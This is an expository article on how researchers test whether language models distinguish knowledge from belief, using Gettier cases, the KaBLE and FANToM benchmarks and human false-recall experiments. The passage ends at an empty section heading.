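# Indirect tests of whether language models attribute knowledge or belief

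## Knowledge, belief and the difference between asking and inferring

Attributing knowledge to someone means treating them as knowing that something is so, while attributing belief means treating them as taking it to be so, whether or not it is. Psychologists have studied both kinds of attribution in adults, children and other primates, and researchers now study them in large language models. In some tests, researchers ask the model directly whether a character knows something or only thinks it. In indirect tests, they give the model a different task, such as completing a sentence, and infer the attribution from the result. Psychologists devised most of these indirect tests for people, and researchers have tried only some of them on models.

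A short story shows the difference such a test has to detect. Nora has a train at twenty past three. She looks at her watch, which keeps good time, correctly sees that it is three o'clock, and puts on her coat. In a second version, the watch stopped at three that morning and Nora has not noticed. She looks at it at three in the afternoon, takes it to be three, and puts on her coat. She is right about the time in both versions, and as far as she can tell, her reason is equally good. The usual verdict is that she knows the time in the first version, but in the second she only believes it and happens to be right.

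People can treat someone as knowing something without using the word "know." A friend might set a clock by Nora's answer in the first version and look for another clock in the second. For a language model, treating a character as knowing something means only that the text it produces, or the probabilities it assigns to words, depend on what the character knows.

English marks the difference between knowledge and belief with two kinds of verb. "Know" is factive, which means that a speaker who uses it assumes the clause that follows is true. Someone who says "Nora knows that it is three" or "Nora doesn't know that it is three" assumes that it is three. "Think" and "believe" are non-factive, so someone can say "Nora thinks that it is three" without assuming that it is.

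People often use "know" more loosely than this. Many expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 US presidential election, and some might say they "knew" she would. Allan Hazlett has argued from such talk that "know" is not factive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most philosophers treat these uses as exaggeration. Some philosophers also recognise a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. For example, a host who asks whether Eugene knows about his surprise party wants to find out whether he has guessed, however weak his evidence. These looser uses matter when counting how often a person or a model produces the word "knew", because the word can appear where nobody has the stricter sense in mind.

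### What knowledge adds to true belief

The stopped watch is a Gettier case, a story in which a belief is justified and true, but true only by luck. Such cases are named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963 against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Nora believes that it is three, it is three, and she has good grounds for her belief, so if she does not know the time, those three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Similar cases appeared before Gettier's. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks up at a stopped clock at the right moment, as OpenStax's *Knowledge* recounts, and around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who runs towards a mirage and finds real water under a rock.

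Gettier cases involve luck in different ways, and people respond to them differently. In one well-known variant, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at its only real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, but ordinary people seem fairly willing to say that he does. So if a model writes "knows" when tested on this case, a researcher learns little about whether the model differs from people.

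Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, a review of research on primates, children and adults, set out four marks for telling when someone is attributing knowledge and not some neighbouring state:

- Knowledge is factive. A person can represent others as knowing only what she herself takes to be true. If she thinks the moon landing happened, she can say that Bob believes it was faked, but not that he knows it.
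- Knowledge is more than true belief. John believes that he has a house key in his pocket. That key fell out of his jacket, but another one, which he has forgotten, is in the other pocket. He is right by coincidence, and it seems wrong to say that he knows.
- Others can know what one does not know oneself. It makes sense to say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper while having no idea where that might be. Phillips and colleagues call this a representation of "egocentric ignorance".
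- Knowledge is not tied to one sense. Nora could learn the time by seeing a watch, by hearing a church bell, or by working it out from when she finished lunch.

Factivity separates knowledge from belief in general, and the last mark separates knowledge from seeing or hearing. Coincidence is the main mark that separates knowledge from true belief. Factivity can't separate those two, because anyone who attributes a *true* belief also takes its content to be true.

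That separation is hard to observe. Nearly all philosophers hold that whoever knows something also believes it, and Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, points out that this makes it difficult to explain why people see an action as driven by one state and not the other. Nora puts on her coat whether her watch is working or stopped, so an observer's correct prediction that she will do so doesn't show whether the observer attributed knowledge or belief to her.

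With the right set-up, though, predictions of action can distinguish attributing knowledge from attributing true belief. *Actual Knowledge*, Phillips and colleagues' reply to critics, describes a 2019 experiment on monkeys by Horschler, Santos and MacLean. The monkeys watched a person see fruit go into one of two containers, after which a screen blocked the person's view. In half of the conditions, the fruit then moved briefly out of its container and back in. In the other half, the container moved off the fruit and back over it. Everything ended up where the person had last seen it, so the person had a true belief about the fruit in both cases. The experimenters measured how long the monkeys looked at what happened next, a standard test of what an animal expected. The monkeys expected the person to reach for the fruit in the right place after the container had moved, but not after the fruit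 had moved.

Daniel Lassiter, one of the critics, had suggested that attributions of true belief could account for the evidence in the original review. If so, the two conditions should have produced the same result, but they did not. The experiment is good evidence against a plain true-belief account, at least for monkeys. It is weaker evidence for a full concept of knowledge, because monkeys would produce the same result if they simply stopped expecting the person to find the fruit once it had moved unseen. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) make a similar point in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*. They allow that a basic notion of knowledge may develop early in childhood and that it is factive, not tied to a single sense, and applicable to things one does not know oneself. Such a notion may still fall short of the adult concept.

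### Three questions about a model

A language model could likewise pass some tests of knowledge attribution without having the adult concept of knowledge. Writers on the subject often conflate three separate questions. The first is whether a model attributes knowledge to a character, in the thin sense that its output changes with what the character has seen or learned. The second is whether the model has a concept of knowledge distinct from true belief. The third is whether the model itself knows anything.

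A model could do well on the first and fail the second. Suppose it wrote "knows" whenever the character is right and "thinks" whenever she is wrong. It would be correct about the working watch, and also about a watch that had stopped at twenty to three, since Nora would then have the time wrong. It would fail only on the watch that stopped at three, where she is right by luck. To detect this, a researcher needs pairs of stories in which the belief is true and reasonable both times and only the luck differs. Stories about false beliefs, which make up most of the research on models, cannot reveal it.

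Saying that a model has a concept is also a claim about what goes on inside it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions that theories of representation commonly impose. An internal state must reliably carry information about the feature it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state changes the output in an intelligible way. In the book's example, grammatical number, researchers train a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then erase that information and check whether the model's verbs stop agreeing. A similar demonstration for knowledge would need an internal state that differs between the working watch and the stopped one and affects what the model writes about Nora. Millière and Buckner add that a full theory must also explain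 what would make such a state *incorrect*, because a representation has to be capable of error.

Behavioural tests measure only a model's output. Millière and Buckner call task performance at best defeasible evidence of the underlying competence, and it can mislead in either direction. A model might produce "thinks" after the stopped-watch story merely because the word "stopped" tends to occur near talk of mistakes. It might also be able to distinguish knowledge from belief but fail the test because the story was long or the instructions were confusing.

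Tests of attribution examine how a model treats characters and uses the concept of knowledge, and they leave open whether the model itself knows anything. Researchers commonly credit a model with knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, object that the same model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and a paraphrase of it with "Hamburg". They compare five philosophical definitions of knowledge, including true belief within a consistent system of beliefs, justified true belief, and belief that comes from intellectual virtue, and work out what each would require of a model. The 100 philosophers and computer scientists they surveyed disagreed about when a model can be said to know, which they traced to slightly different definitions. Whether a model knows facts also doesn't settle how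 well it attributes knowledge to others, since it might fill in every capital city correctly and still fail to work out which characters in a story know them.

### Direct and indirect measures

A direct measure is a question about the attribution itself, such as "Does Nora know that it is three, or does she only think so?" With an indirect measure, researchers infer the attribution from performance on a different task. In *Justified true belief triggers false recall of "knowing"*, Powell, Horne and colleagues (2013) had people read stories in which a character "thought" something and later tested their memory of the wording. If readers wrongly remember "knew", the error may show that they took the character to know it.

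Indirect measures are useful because the answer to a direct question can have several sources. People may tell a survey what they suppose the researcher wants to hear. A model's training text probably included discussions of Russell's clock, so it can also reproduce the textbook verdict without applying the distinction between knowledge and belief anywhere else. With an indirect measure, though, the researcher also has to show that the score depends on how the reader or the model interpreted the character, and not on something else, such as "knew" being the more familiar word.

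An indirect test does not necessarily capture something automatic or unconscious. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how a researcher elicits a response, while "explicit" and "implicit", as psychologists use them, describe whether the process behind it is deliberate or automatic. Their study concerned attitudes to Straattaal, a way of speaking among young people in Dutch cities that draws words from several migrant languages. In one task, respondents match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. The task is indirect because it never asks for an opinion. But a respondent can notice that there are two sorts of word and two sorts of name, settle on a rule and apply it down the whole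 list, as the human volunteers appeared to do.

Oldenhof and colleagues regard the contrast between explicit and implicit in models as mainly one of method, since it is unclear whether models have anything that corresponds to automatic and controlled thought in people. The same caution applies to tests of knowledge attribution. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could work out what a memory test is really measuring, and reason about which answer the tester hopes to see.

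Research on false beliefs uses "explicit" and "implicit" in yet another way. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, use stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it while the first is either present or absent. They call the ending "explicit" when it mentions a belief ("John believes the book is in the...") and "implicit" when it mentions only an action ("John looks for the book in the..."). Here the terms describe only the wording of the last sentence, not the process. Completing the "believes" sentence is close to a direct measure of belief attribution, while completing the "looks for" sentence is an indirect measure.

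### Word probabilities and log odds

Tests like this use the probabilities a language model computes for the next piece of text. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a sentence, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A researcher can read these probabilities directly, without having the model write anything. To study grammar, for example, linguists check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", rather than asking it whether "The keys to the cabinet is" is good English.

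Log odds reduce such a comparison to one number, the logarithm of the probability of one word divided by the probability of another. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, who used the same set of stories, define it as

log₂ ( p(start) / p(end) )

where "start" is the word for the place where the object began and "end" the word for the place where it finished up. Suppose that John left the book in a box and someone moved it to a basket while he was out. If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.12 and "basket" 0.03, the ratio is 4 and the log odds are 2. If John watched the move, and the model now gives "box" 0.02 and "basket" 0.16, the ratio is one eighth and the log odds are −3. Positive values favour the box, negative values the basket, and zero means that the two are equally likely. Rivière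 and colleagues count a positive value as correct when the character has missed the move, and a value of zero or below as correct when he has seen it.

The log odds ignore every other word, so a model that gives both places a very low probability can get the same score as one that has narrowed the choice to those two. A model may also favour "box" for reasons unrelated to John, for example because boxes appear more often in its training text. The change between two versions of a story is then more informative than either value alone. If the log odds rise from −4 when John sees the move to −1 when he misses it, the model's predictions respond to what he saw, even though −1 still counts as a wrong answer. The same calculation would work for "knows" against "thinks" in the two stories about Nora, and those values would also need to be compared between versions.

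The result also depends on which kind of model the researcher tests. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, so its probabilities estimate how such text would continue. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of prompts and good responses, and usually on human rankings of its answers, so its probabilities also reflect what people prefer a chatbot to say. Trott and colleagues tested both kinds where they could, using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They avoided closed commercial models because providers seldom disclose a model's size or how they trained it, and can withdraw it, as happened to the one model in an earlier version of their study. A base model will complete a sentence about Nora, but it cannot reliably follow instructions and may respond to a question about her with more questions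 like it, so researchers who want to ask directly generally use an instruction-tuned model.

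## What models answer when asked directly about belief and knowledge

A team led by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou at Stanford University asked 24 language models direct questions about belief and knowledge. Their test, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and contains 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. According to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025), the team began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half were facts that the team had verified against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half were versions of those facts with a key detail changed to make them false.

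Several tasks use the same sentence but ask different things about it. Zou gives the example of the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). In a verification task, a user says "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains" and asks whether the claim is true. The right answer is no. In a confirmation task, the user says the same thing and asks "Do I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" The right answer is yes, because the user has just said so. Other tasks concern the beliefs of a third person, such as James or Mary, or what one person knows about another's knowledge.

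The models were good at checking facts. Newer ones judged true statements correctly 91.1% of the time and false ones 91.5%, according to the journal's press release on Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). They did much worse at confirming beliefs. Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and older models were 38.6% less likely. Dolan reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

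That last figure is too low to come from guessing. The confirmation questions offer three answers (yes, no and undeterminable), so a model choosing at random would be right about a third of the time. R1 must have been following some rule that usually produced an answer other than "yes".

These models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current models. "Newer" in the press release means released in or after May 2024, and all the models Dolan names were available by early 2025.

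Zou's explanation is that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. Other results complicate this. Newer models correctly identified the false beliefs of third persons, such as James and Mary, 95% of the time, but those of the user only 62.6% of the time. If the models had no concept of belief, they should have failed in both cases.

Another possible explanation is that models trained to be helpful and accurate treat a first-person belief as a claim to check. Someone who tells a chatbot "I believe the shop closes at six" is usually talking about the shop and would want to be told if it actually closes at five, whereas "Mary believes the shop closes at six" is more likely to be about Mary.

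The same ambiguity affects a result that Dolan presents as a possible sign of superficial pattern matching. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question became "Do I *really* believe" the false statement. But people often say "Do I really believe that?" when they are having doubts, so a different answer is not obviously a mistake.

### Answering a different question

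Nguyen and Salim tested this kind of explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They took KaBLE's first-person confirmation task and replaced "believe" with 18 expressions, so that a question might read "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The right answer was always yes. They gave all 18,000 questions to each of ten open-weight, instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and measured the gap in accuracy between factual and false claims.

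The average gap varied with the wording, from +50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 for "I seriously doubt", with 49 for "I am certain" and 28 for "I believe". The wording should have made little difference if the models simply could not attribute false beliefs. Moving "Yes" to second or third place among the options did not remove the gap, so it does not come from a preference for answer (A).

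The gap for "seriously doubt" is negative, as expected if a model checks whether the user is *right* instead of whether the user holds the stated attitude. Such a model would answer yes when X is false, because the user is right to doubt it, and no when X is true, because the doubt is misplaced. The correct answer is yes in both cases, so the model would be wrong only when X is true. A general reluctance to say "yes" near a false claim would have produced a positive gap here too.

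The user's stated confidence also affected accuracy, but only at the top of the scale. When the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models got at least 73% of answers right for both factual and false claims, and usually more than 90%. At "100% confident", their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points on false claims but barely changed on factual ones. This may be because people say "60% confident" to describe their state of mind and "100% confident" to insist that the claim is true.

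Nguyen and Salim call their explanation "task confusion", meaning that the models check whether the claim is true when they should report what the user said. The models' written reasoning supports this. The researchers had another model sort 9,000 passages of this reasoning by main strategy, and its labels agreed fairly well with their own on a separate sample. About 43% of the passages checked the facts. On false claims, answers that followed such a passage were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B first restated the question as whether the statement was true, then corrected the pope's name and the religion, and answered no.

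This is only a correlation, because some questions that prompt fact-checking might also be harder to answer. So Nguyen and Salim also added an instruction to the end of the question. In one version they required the model to check the facts first, in another they told it that it might or might not do so, and in a third they told it that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

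| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking optional | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

A single sentence could not have taught the models what a belief is, so they must already have been able to do most of the task. However, the instruction both forbade fact-checking and reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. The "optional" version contained the same reminder without the ban, and raised accuracy for the four positive belief verbs by only 8.5 points, compared with 32.4 for the version with the ban. The ban therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

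Fact-checking did not account for the whole problem. When models were told not to fact-check, their accuracy for those four verbs was still about 14 points higher on factual claims (94.5%) than on false ones. Some models may have ignored the instruction, or there may be a second cause.

For "vaguely remember", part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring. Like "know", "remember that" is usually factive, so if Urban III did not call the First Crusade, nobody can remember that he did. A model that answers "no" might be applying this rule correctly, but the test marks that answer wrong. This would help explain why accuracy reached only 62.0% for this expression but passed 80% for the others. It can't explain the large gap for "I am certain", because people can be certain of false things. Nguyen and Salim did not test this explanation.

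The averages also hide large differences between models. With the verb "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%, close to the figure for the same Llama model in the original KaBLE study. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed only 33%, although it is from a newer family, so newer models do not automatically do better. It confirmed 96% when told not to check facts, which suggests that it did not lack the ability.

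Evidence from inside the models is weaker. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when producing the next one. In all ten models, the share of attention on the false claim was higher before wrong answers than before right ones, and in nine the difference was statistically significant, even after Nguyen and Salim controlled for the claim's length. They then reduced the attention the models could give the claim when answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging the same kind of claim true or false fell only from 83% to 80%. The gain did not come merely from saying "yes" more often, which would have ruined the model's score on the second task. But the other nine models improved by about one point at most, and one got worse. Some were already near the maximum, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was well below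 it and still did not improve.

### What a correct answer is worth

Models can get a KaBLE question wrong by answering a different question, but they can also get one right with almost no understanding. The answer to "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" is yes, and so is the answer to "I glorp that X. Do I glorp that X?", even though "glorp" is an invented verb. In about 17% of the passages that Nguyen and Salim had sorted, the model only noted that the question repeated the statement. In one such passage, Llama 3.1 8B treated the claim itself as already given as true. It answered correctly about the user's belief while apparently thinking about the claim instead.

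KaBLE's questions about knowledge have a related weakness. Some involve nested statements, such as "James knows that Mary knows that X". Because "know" is factive, this statement implies that Mary knows X, which in turn implies that X is true. But when X is a familiar fact, a model can ignore James and Mary and answer correctly by checking only whether X is true, the same habit that produces wrong answers about belief.

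Dolan reports that Gemini 2 Flash and some other leading models did well on the nested questions, but that models gave inconsistent reasons even for correct answers. They sometimes relied on the fact that knowledge implies truth, and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. When a prompt said that someone *knew* something false, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction. They usually tried to verify the statement or just rejected it.

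KaBLE also varies only whether the statement is true, so it has no counterpart to Nora's stopped watch.

### Newer models

Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models. Some evidence about more recent ones comes from FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss information. The questions ask what a participant believes, which participants know the answer to a factual question, and who has access to a given piece of information. The last two types directly test knowledge attribution in the thin sense.

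*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun on a sample of 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions. Under the benchmark's strictest measure, a model gets credit for a scenario only by answering every question about it correctly. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Graduate students had scored 87.5 in the original study.

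Models have improved a lot since 2023. The size of the remaining gap between models and humans is less certain, because the rerun used a smaller sample and had a language model grade the answers, while the human score comes from the original study. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since the rerun.

The models made several kinds of errors. In one conversation, Josue described volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrived, but Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. In another, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left out Cash, who had been there to hear what was said, because he had not explicitly shown that he had taken it in. Models did better when choosing between two descriptions of a belief than when listing everyone who knew something, whereas people scored about the same on both. A model's apparent ability to attribute knowledge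 can therefore depend on the form of the question.

Some of the answers scored as errors may not have been errors. In one scenario, Elena hears about Collin's New Year tradition and leaves. Nina comes in later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The benchmark's answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he thinks she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The post concedes that the model's answer is not obviously wrong.

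### Gettier cases and other thought experiments

A researcher could test directly whether a model distinguishes knowledge from lucky true belief by giving it both stories about Nora and asking whether she knows the time. Searches of arXiv and the web turned up no study that tests language models on Gettier cases, though one may exist.

The nearest study concerns another kind of knowledge, knowing how to do something. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, used two stories that earlier research had given to English and Japanese speakers. In one, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. When asked whether this person knows how to ski, 68% of Japanese speakers said yes, compared with 19% of English speakers. In the other, someone gains the ability to sing well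 by artificial means, without training. 79% of English speakers said that this person knows how to sing well, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers. Because the two differences run in opposite directions, they can't be explained by one group being generally more willing to say that someone knows how to do something. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that English "know" and Japanese "shitte-iru" express different concepts of knowing how.

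Commercial chatbots given cases of this kind in both languages disagreed with one another and gave internally inconsistent answers. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't provide an error rate. It does show a difficulty in scoring a model's direct answers about knowledge, because an answer that looks wrong by the standards of one language may be right by those of another. A Gettier test would need to compare a model's answers with those of people who had read the same stories in the same language.

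A direct test would also need several versions of each question. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* asked language models about free will and determinism and found that they understood the scenarios better than human participants did, but that their verdicts were highly sensitive to framing and question order. If verdicts about knowledge are equally unstable, a single answer about Nora will be weak evidence of how a model usually treats such cases. Asking the same model a hundred times would not solve this, because its answers are not like those of a hundred different readers.

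Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, since a model could be repeating the textbook verdict on stopped clocks, just as it could repeat that "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is an odd thing to say. Changing the details only partly helps, because a story about someone who reads a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees on a day when it happens to be 21 degrees has the same structure. The question "Does she know the temperature, or only believe it?" also makes the purpose of the story plain. Asking for reasons would not settle the matter, because a model's explanation may not match how it arrived at its answer. When asked directly, a model could answer that Nora does not know the time, and still write "Nora knew it was three" when summarising the same story.

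## False recall of "knew" in human readers

Psychologists have studied how people attribute knowledge by counting how often readers misremember "thought" as "knew". This false recall task builds on older research into how people remember what they have read or heard.

### Memory for meaning

People forget the exact wording of a sentence much sooner than its meaning. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages and asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. One passage mentioned a man who sent a letter to Galileo. When the test came immediately, listeners noticed most changes. After about half a minute more of the passage, they seldom noticed rewording that kept the meaning, but they still noticed when the test sentence had Galileo sending the letter to the man.

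John Bransford and Jeffery Franks showed in 1971 that people also merge the meanings of separate sentences. Participants heard sentences such as "The ants were in the kitchen" and "The ants ate the sweet jelly", mixed in with sentences on other subjects. Later, they were most confident of having heard a long sentence that combined all the details about the ants, although nobody had read it to them. Psychologists call this merging of a sentence with its context semantic integration.

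Dedre Gentner applied the idea to single verbs in *Testing The Psychological Reality of a Representational Model* (1978), which described the meaning of a verb as a network of simpler parts. To give something is to cause it to pass to someone else, and to pay is to give money that one owes. So a person who hears that Ida gave Sam some money and that she owed it to him has all the parts of the meaning of "pay" without having heard the word.

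Gentner read people short passages that contained a general verb such as "gave" and had them fill in blanks from memory. Half of the passages included extra information, such as the fact that the giver owed the money. Those who heard about the debt often wrote "paid", while the others tended to remember "gave". *Integrating verb meanings into context* (Gentner, 1981) describes further experiments in which participants also made the mistake when they only had to recognise the verb. The strength of the effect depended on whether the general verb or the extra information came first.

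The knowledge version replaces "gave" with "thought", and the debt with facts about the character's evidence and whether the character is right. On the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief, "thought" plus those facts amounts to "knew". Few people would dispute that paying involves giving what one owes, but philosophers disagree about whether knowledge has parts at all. The recall task can work either way, because a reader might recognise that a character knows something without building the concept from parts. False recall of "knew" therefore doesn't show that people think of knowledge as belief with something added.

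Readers can also confuse "thought" with "knew" regardless of what happens in the story. In another of Gentner's experiments, people recalling sentences confused two verbs more often when the verbs' meanings overlapped more. Some readers of every version of a story will write "knew" for this reason, so the rate of false recall in a single version is weak evidence that the story led readers to attribute knowledge.

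### Why researchers distrusted surveys

Researchers who surveyed people on whether lucky true beliefs count as knowledge had reached conflicting conclusions. *The folk conception of knowledge* (Starmans and Friedman, 2012) reported four experiments in which people attributed knowledge only when a belief was both true and justified, but also did so in Gettier cases. In one story, Peter leaves his watch on a table, and while he showers, a burglar replaces it with an identical one. Peter is right that there is a watch on the table, and participants tended to say that he knows it.

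Starmans and Friedman found an exception when the character relied on what they called "apparent" evidence. A plausible example is a story that goes back to the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Mike's colleague Nogot skilfully tricks him into believing that Nogot owns a Ford. Another colleague, Havit, seems not to own a car but secretly owns a Ford. Mike is therefore right that someone in his office owns a Ford, but the evidence that convinced him was fake and had nothing to do with Havit's car.

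Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, reached the opposite conclusion about Gettier cases in general. Their participants agreed that the characters' beliefs were justified, but attributed knowledge significantly less often than in matched stories about ordinary true beliefs. The pattern held across several kinds of Gettier case and did not vary with participants' ethnicity or gender.

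Starmans and Friedman replied that the questions had biased participants towards denying knowledge, and that a closer look at the responses showed participants had attributed it. They also said their critics had misunderstood the distinction between apparent and authentic evidence. Nagel and her colleagues answered that Starmans and Friedman now explained the distinction in such a demanding way that authentic evidence would always produce knowledge. It would then be trivial to claim that people attribute knowledge to anyone with a justified true belief based on authentic evidence.

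Part of the dispute is about which comparison matters. Suppose 60% of participants say that a character knows in a Gettier case, and 85% say so in a matched ordinary case. A majority attributed knowledge in the Gettier case, as Starmans and Friedman would expect, but fewer did so than in the ordinary case, as Nagel and her colleagues would expect. Both results could be correct without settling whether ordinary people share the philosophers' concept of knowledge.

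The form of the question can have an even larger effect than that. *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?*, by Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 186 people read about Brian, a ten-year-old who believes the Pythagorean theorem because he dreamed it was true. When his teacher introduces the theorem a few days later, Brian thinks that he already knew it. Some participants could only agree or disagree that Brian "already knew" the theorem was true, and 74.7% of them agreed. Others had to choose between saying that he "thought he already knew" and that he "really did already know", and only 40.4% of them attributed knowledge to him.

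Gonnerman and colleagues were investigating protagonist projection, in which a speaker describes a situation in words that a character would use. For example, someone might say that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until two doctors proved otherwise. In an earlier study by Wesley Buckwalter, 91% of participants took such a sentence to mean that everyone thought they knew. If people read "Brian already knew" this way, many who agreed with it were not attributing knowledge to Brian. But Gonnerman and colleagues concluded from all their experiments that few participants had read the knowledge claims this way.

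The 34-point drop for Brian might have another cause. "Really did already know" may suggest a stricter standard than "already knew", and "thought he already knew" gives a doubtful participant an easy alternative. Researchers commonly use paired options like these to control for projection, as Nagel and her colleagues did. The options may therefore reduce projection but also make participants less willing to attribute knowledge.

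Survey participants also treat questions as part of a conversation. In one experiment that Gonnerman and colleagues describe, people rated their satisfaction with their marriage and with their life. The two ratings were less closely related when the marriage question came first, apparently because people then took "your life" to mean their life apart from their marriage. Similarly, a participant asked whether a delusional man knows something may find the answer too obvious to be worth giving and look for another meaning in the question.

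Critics of surveys about knowledge also worried about demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Gettier stories are strange enough that some readers may suspect a trick and deny knowledge to be safe. Participants who do neither must still turn their impression of the character into a yes or no, or a number on a scale. Two people with the same impression can answer differently if one has a stricter standard for saying "knows".

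Zach Horne, who had adapted Gentner's method to knowledge with Derek Powell and other psychologists, argued in *Semantic integration as a method for investigating concepts* (2013) that such problems were a good reason to use a memory task instead. The task protects well against demand effects because participants try to remember the text accurately, so anyone who wants to please the experimenter will try to write "thought". The task protects less well against differing standards, because a participant who can't remember the verb still has to decide what to write.

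### The detective experiments

In Powell and colleagues' 2013 study, participants read a story about a detective, in which one sentence used "thought" to describe what the detective believed about the case. They then read an unrelated text, which gave them time to forget the wording. Finally, they saw the sentence again with the verb left blank and filled it in from memory. The researchers measured the percentage of participants in each group who wrote "knew".

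| The detective's belief | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and true | 39% | 42% |
| Unjustified | 18% | |
| Gettier case | | 47% |
| False | | 23% |

In Experiment 1, the story affected which verb readers remembered. They wrote "knew" more than twice as often when the detective's belief was justified and true. But the two versions of the story differed both in the quality of the detective's evidence and in whether the detective was right, so either difference, or both, could explain the 21-point gap.

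In Experiment 2, 23% of readers wrote "knew" even when the detective's belief was false. Some probably confused the two verbs, and others may have used "knew" loosely to mean "was sure", so the differences from this baseline are the informative figures. The rate was 19 percentage points higher when the detective was right for ordinary reasons and 24 points higher when he or she was right by luck.

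If 23% of readers would have written "knew" whatever the story said, then roughly a quarter of the remaining 77% wrote it because the detective had a justified true belief. The others wrote something else, perhaps because they remembered "thought" correctly. A reader who attributes knowledge but remembers the original word can give the same answer as one who doesn't attribute knowledge, so the task can compare groups of readers but can't show whether a particular reader attributed knowledge to the detective.

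The Gettier result is harder to interpret. Readers wrote "knew" slightly more often when the detective was right by luck than when right in the ordinary way. This fits Starmans and Friedman's claim that people attribute knowledge in Gettier cases. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the task measures whether the character is right rather than whether readers attribute knowledge. Readers who wrote "knew" more often whenever the detective was right would produce the same pattern in both experiments.

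A result like this also cannot rule out a moderate effect of luck. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 90 readers for each version of the story to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 42% to 23%, and about 360 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 42% to 32%. An experiment large enough to distinguish true beliefs from false ones can therefore still miss a real difference between knowledge and lucky true belief.

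Neither experiment included a belief that was clearly true but unjustified, like Brian's. Testing one would show whether evidence matters when the character is right. It would also independently check the survey in which three quarters of participants said that Brian already knew. If readers seldom replaced "thought" with "knew" in a story like his, it would seem more likely that the survey question itself prompted those answers.

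### Different kinds of luck

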